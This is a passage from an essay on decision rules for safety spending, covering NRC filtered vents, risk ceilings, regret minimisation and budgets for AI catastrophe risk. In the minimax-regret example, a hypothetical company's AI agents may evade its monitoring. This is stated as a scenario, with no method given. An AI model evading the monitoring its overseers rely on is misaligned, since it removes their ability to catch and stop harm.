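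The filters failed the cost-benefit test by a wide margin. The NRC's *Regulatory Analysis and Backfitting for the Consideration of Additional Requirements* put the cost of filtered vents at $520 million to $670 million. Its best estimate of their benefits was $42 million to $87 million, and its high estimate was $160 million to $230 million. Stronger vents without filters were much cheaper but also failed the test.

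A later NRC summary gives the results for a single reactor:

| | Stronger vents without filters | Stronger vents with filters |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | $0.8 million | $1.3 million |
| Cost | $2.0 million | $16.1 million |
| Net benefit | −$1.3 million | −$14.8 million |
| Net benefit if core damage is ten times as frequent | $5.7 million | −$2.7 million |
| Net benefit if avoided radiation exposure is also worth twice as much | $7.4 million | $0.4 million |

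The filter alone costs $14.1 million and adds about $560,000 in benefits, so its benefits would have to be 25 times as large to cover its cost. In the last row, filtered vents are better than doing nothing, but unfiltered vents are $7 million better than filtered ones.

An unfiltered vent also has to be placed so that the gas passes through the containment's pool of water, which traps some of the radioactive material. The analysts estimated that an unfiltered vent that bypassed the pool would raise expected damage outside the plant from about $38,000 a year to as much as $630,000.

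The staff recommended filters anyway, because of benefits they couldn't express in money. These containments are likely to fail once the core melts, so a filter would add a barrier where the existing ones are weak. It would also reduce the plant's reliance on evacuation, limit land contamination after people had left, and protect against errors in the estimated frequency of accidents. The staff rated each option on 11 such factors, giving it up to three arrows for each.

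The arrows can't be converted to dollars, but the staff could calculate that the unquantified benefits would need to be worth between $430 million and $630 million, or roughly 5 to 15 times the benefits they had quantified. A value that high seems hard to justify. Several factors, such as defense in depth, independent barriers and uncertainty, describe much the same advantage, so counting them separately exaggerates it. The calculation that multiplies the core damage frequency by ten already allows for a large error in that frequency, and the filters still fail the cost-benefit test.

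In March 2013, the NRC's five-member Commission ordered the stronger vents without filters. Going by the numbers alone, it would have added no further requirement, and its staff had recommended a different option. The Commission also began work on a rule about filtering, for which the staff would consider both filters on the vents and ways to achieve a similar reduction with existing equipment. The agency's chairman, Macfarlane (2013), told Congress in a letter that the NRC's independent advisory committee had endorsed the second approach. The Commission also asked the staff to seek detailed guidance on the use of unquantified factors.

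The staff dropped their recommendation two years later. Satorius (2015), in *Evaluation of the Containment Protection and Release Reduction*, explains that a more detailed study had found a lower frequency of core damage from long power failures. The study also found that adding water during an accident could prevent many containment failures even without a filter, and that a filter would be of limited use when radioactive material escaped by another route. The risk of fatal cancer for each person living nearby was already less than a tenth of the level in the NRC's safety goals, so a filter didn't count as a substantial improvement.

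In August 2015, the Commission voted 3–1 against even asking the public to comment on filters, according to a press release in TMIA's *Markey* (2015) by Senator Edward Markey, a critic of the decision. Satorius reports that most other countries were requiring filters at the majority of their plants, apparently because they considered it sufficient that filters reduce releases in a severe accident. Japan's regulator made filtered vents a condition for restarting reactors, according to Enformable's *A Fukushima Lesson Unlearned* (2015), an article critical of the American decision.

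### A ceiling on risk

The NRC's safety goals are an example of how a limit on risk can settle a debate about cost. Under a strict limit, a company must bring the total risk from its activities below it, whatever the cost.

Suppose a regulator decides that no plant may expose a neighbor to more than a one-in-10,000 chance of death a year. Plant A exposes each of its 1,000 neighbors to a one-in-5,000 chance, and Plant B exposes each of its 100,000 neighbors to a one-in-20,000 chance. Halving the risk costs the same at either plant. Over ten years, it would save one life at A and 25 at B. Halving the risk at B therefore has the higher expected value, but the limit requires the regulator to fix A first.

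The argument for the ceiling is fairness. A's neighbors may have gained little from the plant and never agreed to the danger, and it seems wrong to leave them in danger because there are so few of them. But the ceiling means that 24 more people will die every ten years. The regulator might also find a cheaper way to treat A's neighbors fairly, such as paying them to move.

A ceiling on risk can change both the order of measures and the amount spent. Measures that bring a risk below the ceiling come first, and a company may have to pay for them whatever they cost. The company may also stop too early if it ignores cheap improvements once it has met the ceiling. A reasonable compromise is to use a ceiling to protect individuals and then spend the rest of the budget by expected value.

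### Spending until the cost is grossly disproportionate

British safety law requires employers to do more than balance costs and benefits. They must keep reducing a risk until the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If a regulator interpreted "grossly disproportionate" as more than three times the benefit, a company would have to adopt measures that cost up to $42.6 million per expected death avoided, which is three times the American value of a statistical life.

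This rule makes sense if companies tend to understate the benefits of safety measures and overstate the costs. It also reflects the view that someone who profits from endangering others shouldn't be allowed to trade those people's lives against money at an even rate. But the extra money could often save more lives elsewhere, and a regulator who suspects that estimates are biased can correct them directly.

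If the same multiple applies to every measure, the rule raises total spending without changing how the measures rank. The ranking can change if regulators apply a larger multiple to some dangers than to others. Justifying the American filters would take a very large multiple, because filtered vents cost about 12 times their quantified benefit and the filter alone costs 25 times the benefit it adds.

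### Extra weight on the worst outcomes

A risk-averse decision-maker counts each death in a large disaster as worse than a death in a small accident. Suppose one measure prevents three accidents a year that would each kill ten people, and another removes a one-in-1,000 yearly chance of a disaster that would kill 20,000. The first prevents 30 expected deaths a year and the second 20. If the harm of an event is proportional to the number of deaths raised to the power of 1.2, the second measure is worth about three times as much as the first.

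A good reason to give large disasters some extra weight is that twenty thousand deaths in one city could overwhelm its hospitals and wreck its economy, while the same number spread over many years and places would not. But an analyst can estimate those additional losses and include them in the expected harm. Extra weight would then count them twice, and choosing the second measure would mean accepting ten more deaths in an average year.

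Risk aversion is the best argument for keeping American air marshals, who cost $1.2 billion a year according to Stewart and Mueller (2012). *Aviation Security, Risk Assessment, and Risk Aversion for Public Decisionmaking* (Stewart and Mueller 2013) tests this argument. A risk-neutral government would install secondary cockpit barriers and drop the marshals, however likely an attack was. But a very risk-averse decision-maker would have a 48% chance of preferring to keep the marshals, even if the probability of an attack were only 1% a year.

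The 48% reflects uncertainty about how well the security measures work and how much damage an attack would do. Even someone extremely averse to disaster would therefore be about as likely to drop the marshals as to keep them. Stewart and Mueller add that few government agencies, if any, are this risk-averse.

Marshals and barriers both prevent hijackings, so giving hijackings more weight makes both more valuable, and barriers remain the better buy. Risk aversion also affects whether marshals are worth adding to the barriers. It changes how measures rank mainly when they prevent disasters of different sizes.

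### Minimizing the largest regret

Some people would avoid using probabilities when nobody can estimate them well. One way is to minimize the largest possible regret, where regret is how much less a choice achieves than the best choice would have.

The hypothetical AI company could use this rule to choose between monitoring, which prevents either 5,000 deaths or none, and a wider misuse filter, which prevents 2,000 either way. The company's largest possible regret is 2,000 deaths if it buys monitoring and 3,000 if it buys the filter, so under this rule it should buy monitoring.

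This rule is appealing because executives don't have to agree on how likely monitoring is to work. But it has a serious drawback, which is that it ignores evidence about that likelihood. The company would choose monitoring even with strong evidence that it had only a 1% chance of working, when it would avert just 50 deaths on average.

The rule also lets an option that nobody chooses affect the decision. Suppose the company could instead isolate its agents from outside networks, which would avert 4,000 deaths if the agents can evade monitoring and none if they can't.

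| | Deaths averted if monitoring works | Deaths averted if agents evade it | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 5,000 | 0 | 4,000 |
| Misuse filter | 2,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Isolation | 0 | 4,000 | 5,000 |

The company now buys the filter, although it has learned nothing new about the filter or monitoring. Minimizing regret can therefore change how measures rank. It can also greatly increase spending, because omitting a measure that would have prevented a catastrophe almost always causes more regret than buying one that turns out not to be needed.

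### Ignoring very small probabilities

A company that follows expected value strictly can spend its whole budget on one imaginary disaster. If someone describes a danger with a one-in-a-trillion chance of killing a quadrillion future people, its expected harm is 1,000 deaths, and a more extreme story would raise that number. Treating every probability below some level as zero prevents this and also removes the estimates most likely to come from a mistaken model.

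Analysts can make almost any probability small by dividing up the danger. Suppose 1,000 laboratories each have a one-in-two-million chance every year of an accident that kills a million people. Someone who ignores chances below one in a million would ignore every laboratory. Together, the laboratories have about a one-in-2,000 chance of such an accident each year, which is an expected toll of 500 deaths a year.

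Analysts can reduce this problem by applying the cutoff to the combined danger over a long period rather than to the effect of a single measure, because many useful measures reduce the chance of catastrophe only slightly. The cutoff is still arbitrary, and two risks on either side of it may be almost identical. Like a ceiling, this rule changes both the order of measures and the amount spent, since it gives no value to a measure against an ignored danger.

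### How much to spend on AI risk

Changing the decision rule often changes total spending more than it changes how measures rank. But expected value can by itself justify very large budgets. Jones (2025) starts *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* by calculating that if avoiding one expected death is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than annual US economic output per person, which is about $85,000.

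For comparison, Jones cites estimates that Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output to limit Covid-19, which had a death rate of about 0.3%. A 1% risk from AI would be about three times that death rate.

The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk, so the right budget also depends on how much risk the money would remove. In Jones's model:

remaining risk = risk that money can't remove + removable risk × (1 − ξ)^(years of GDP spent)

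GDP is the country's yearly output, and ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that spending one year's GDP would eliminate. In the main case, AI has a 1% chance of causing human extinction in ten years, money can remove half of that risk, and ξ is also one half. This case also assumes that people care only about themselves, not about future generations.

| Assumptions | Best yearly spending |
|---|---|
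| Main case | 15.8% of GDP |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

When safety spending is more effective, the best budget can be smaller, because people can buy most of the available safety for less. When spending is very ineffective, the best budget is zero. Jones ran 10 million trials with assumptions drawn at random from wide ranges, and the best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in a third of the trials.

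These budgets seem much too high for the risks. In the main case, spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person and lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth only $33,000 per person. This mismatch apparently arises because the model counts ten years of safety spending when calculating the benefit but only one year of lost consumption when calculating the cost.

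Counting all ten years of cost, with the rest of the main case unchanged, reduces the best budget to zero. Spending is then worthwhile only if the initial risk is above about 2.4%, and the best budget is 15.8% of GDP at a risk of 10%. At a 1% risk, spending is worthwhile only if a year's GDP would remove more than about 80% of the removable risk. The average of 8.1% has the same problem, as does the conclusion in the Jones abstract that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most cases.

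AI safety may still be a good investment. In the model, the first billion dollars buys only slightly more safety than the hundredth billion. But a few cheap measures may be far better than the rest, so it makes more sense to estimate what a particular set of measures would achieve.

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley do this in a forthcoming book chapter. They consider a set of American government programs against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, including vaccine research, pathogen detection and AI safety research. They expect the programs to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points.

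The programs would save about 181,500 American lives on average. Shulman and Thornley use a low value of $7 million per life and discount the benefits by 7% a year for ten years, which makes the benefits worth $646 billion. They argue that even governments that ignore foreigners and future generations should therefore pay for the programs. Voters could accept this argument because it relies on what people already pay for their own safety.

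The weak point is the figure of 0.1 percentage points, which is a judgment about what the programs could achieve. With the other figures unchanged, the programs would cost more than they are worth if they reduced the risk by less than about 0.06 points. Shulman and Thornley expect the same money to cut each American's risk of death by about 11 times as much as it would in the main case of Jones's model. People who disagree about spending on catastrophic risk may therefore disagree less about the value of life than about whether anyone knows how to spend the money well.

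Lower estimates of the danger can still justify substantial budgets. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* applies the same method to forecasts from a 2022 tournament. The forecasters gave AI a 0.73% chance of killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2050. Removing 1% of that risk would be worth about $8.4 billion to the United States, or $300 million a year. The post describes its calculations as unchecked, and it doesn't identify a program that would achieve that reduction.

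### Judging catastrophes together

Applying Jones's main result separately to AI, pandemics and nuclear war would use 47% of GDP. Each budget might look reasonable by itself, but paying for one leaves people with less to spend on the others. The economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed in 2015 that, for this reason, judging catastrophes one at a time can give the wrong answer.

In an invented example, Disaster A has a 20% chance and Disaster B has a 10% chance. They can't both happen, and either would leave people with a sixth of their normal income. Preventing A costs 20% of income and preventing B costs 30%. Hardship rises as income falls, from one at normal income to two at half that income and six at a sixth.

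If B were the only threat, average hardship would be (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 6), or 1.5. Preventing it would leave everyone with 70% of their income and a hardship of 1 ÷ 0.7, or 1.43. Preventing B therefore passes the test by itself. So does preventing A, which would lower hardship from 2 to 1.25. But the result is different when both threats exist:

| Disasters prevented | Average hardship |
|---|---|
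| Neither | 2.50 |
| A only | 1.88 |
| B only | 2.86 |
| Both | 2.00 |

The best choice is to prevent A and live with the risk of B. After people have paid to prevent A, giving up another 30% of their original income to prevent B would hurt them more than removing its 10% chance would help them.

When any one catastrophe would be final, there is also an opposite effect, because preventing one makes preventing the others more worthwhile. Neither effect matters much when measures are cheap. A company choosing between a $10 million filter and a $20 million monitoring system can safely ignore both effects, but a government planning to spend a tenth of its country's income needs to account for them.

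### Counting future generations

Extinction would also prevent future generations from existing. People disagree about whether that is a loss in the same sense as a death, since nobody would be alive to miss out. People who think it is such a loss have a reason to spend much more on preventing extinction.

Jones considers a modest version, which counts one future generation as large as today's population. This raises the best budget in the main case from 15.8% of GDP to 29.5%. With a correction for the missing years of cost, the best budget rises from zero to about 5%, so counting one generation is enough to make the corrected main case support spending.

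Counting trillions of future people would justify almost any sacrifice for a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction. Shulman and Thornley argue that voters would never accept such a policy. They also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would achieve most of the same reduction in risk, because it already justifies the most effective measures. It mainly fails to justify measures such as refuges, which would save few people in a disaster but could help the survivors rebuild civilization.

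Counting future generations doesn't change the ranking of measures that reduce the same danger in the same way. If DNA screening prevents twice as many engineered pandemics of every size as a filter on AI models does, it is twice as good no matter how many future people are counted. The ranking can change when the measures address different dangers, one more likely to kill many people and the other more likely to kill everyone.

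In the tournament, for example, forecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2050 at 1.83% and of an AI catastrophe at 0.73%, but they gave AI three times the chance of causing extinction (0.03% against 0.01%). If a catastrophe short of extinction kills a tenth of humanity, the expected deaths are about 19 million from nuclear war and about 10 million from AI.

Suppose two measures cost the same, and one would remove 1% of the danger from nuclear war while the other would remove 1% of the danger from AI. The measure against nuclear war is better if only people alive at the time count. If humanity could recover fully from anything short of extinction, the measure against AI becomes better once more than about 45 billion future people count as much as people alive today. That is roughly five times the expected population in 2050.
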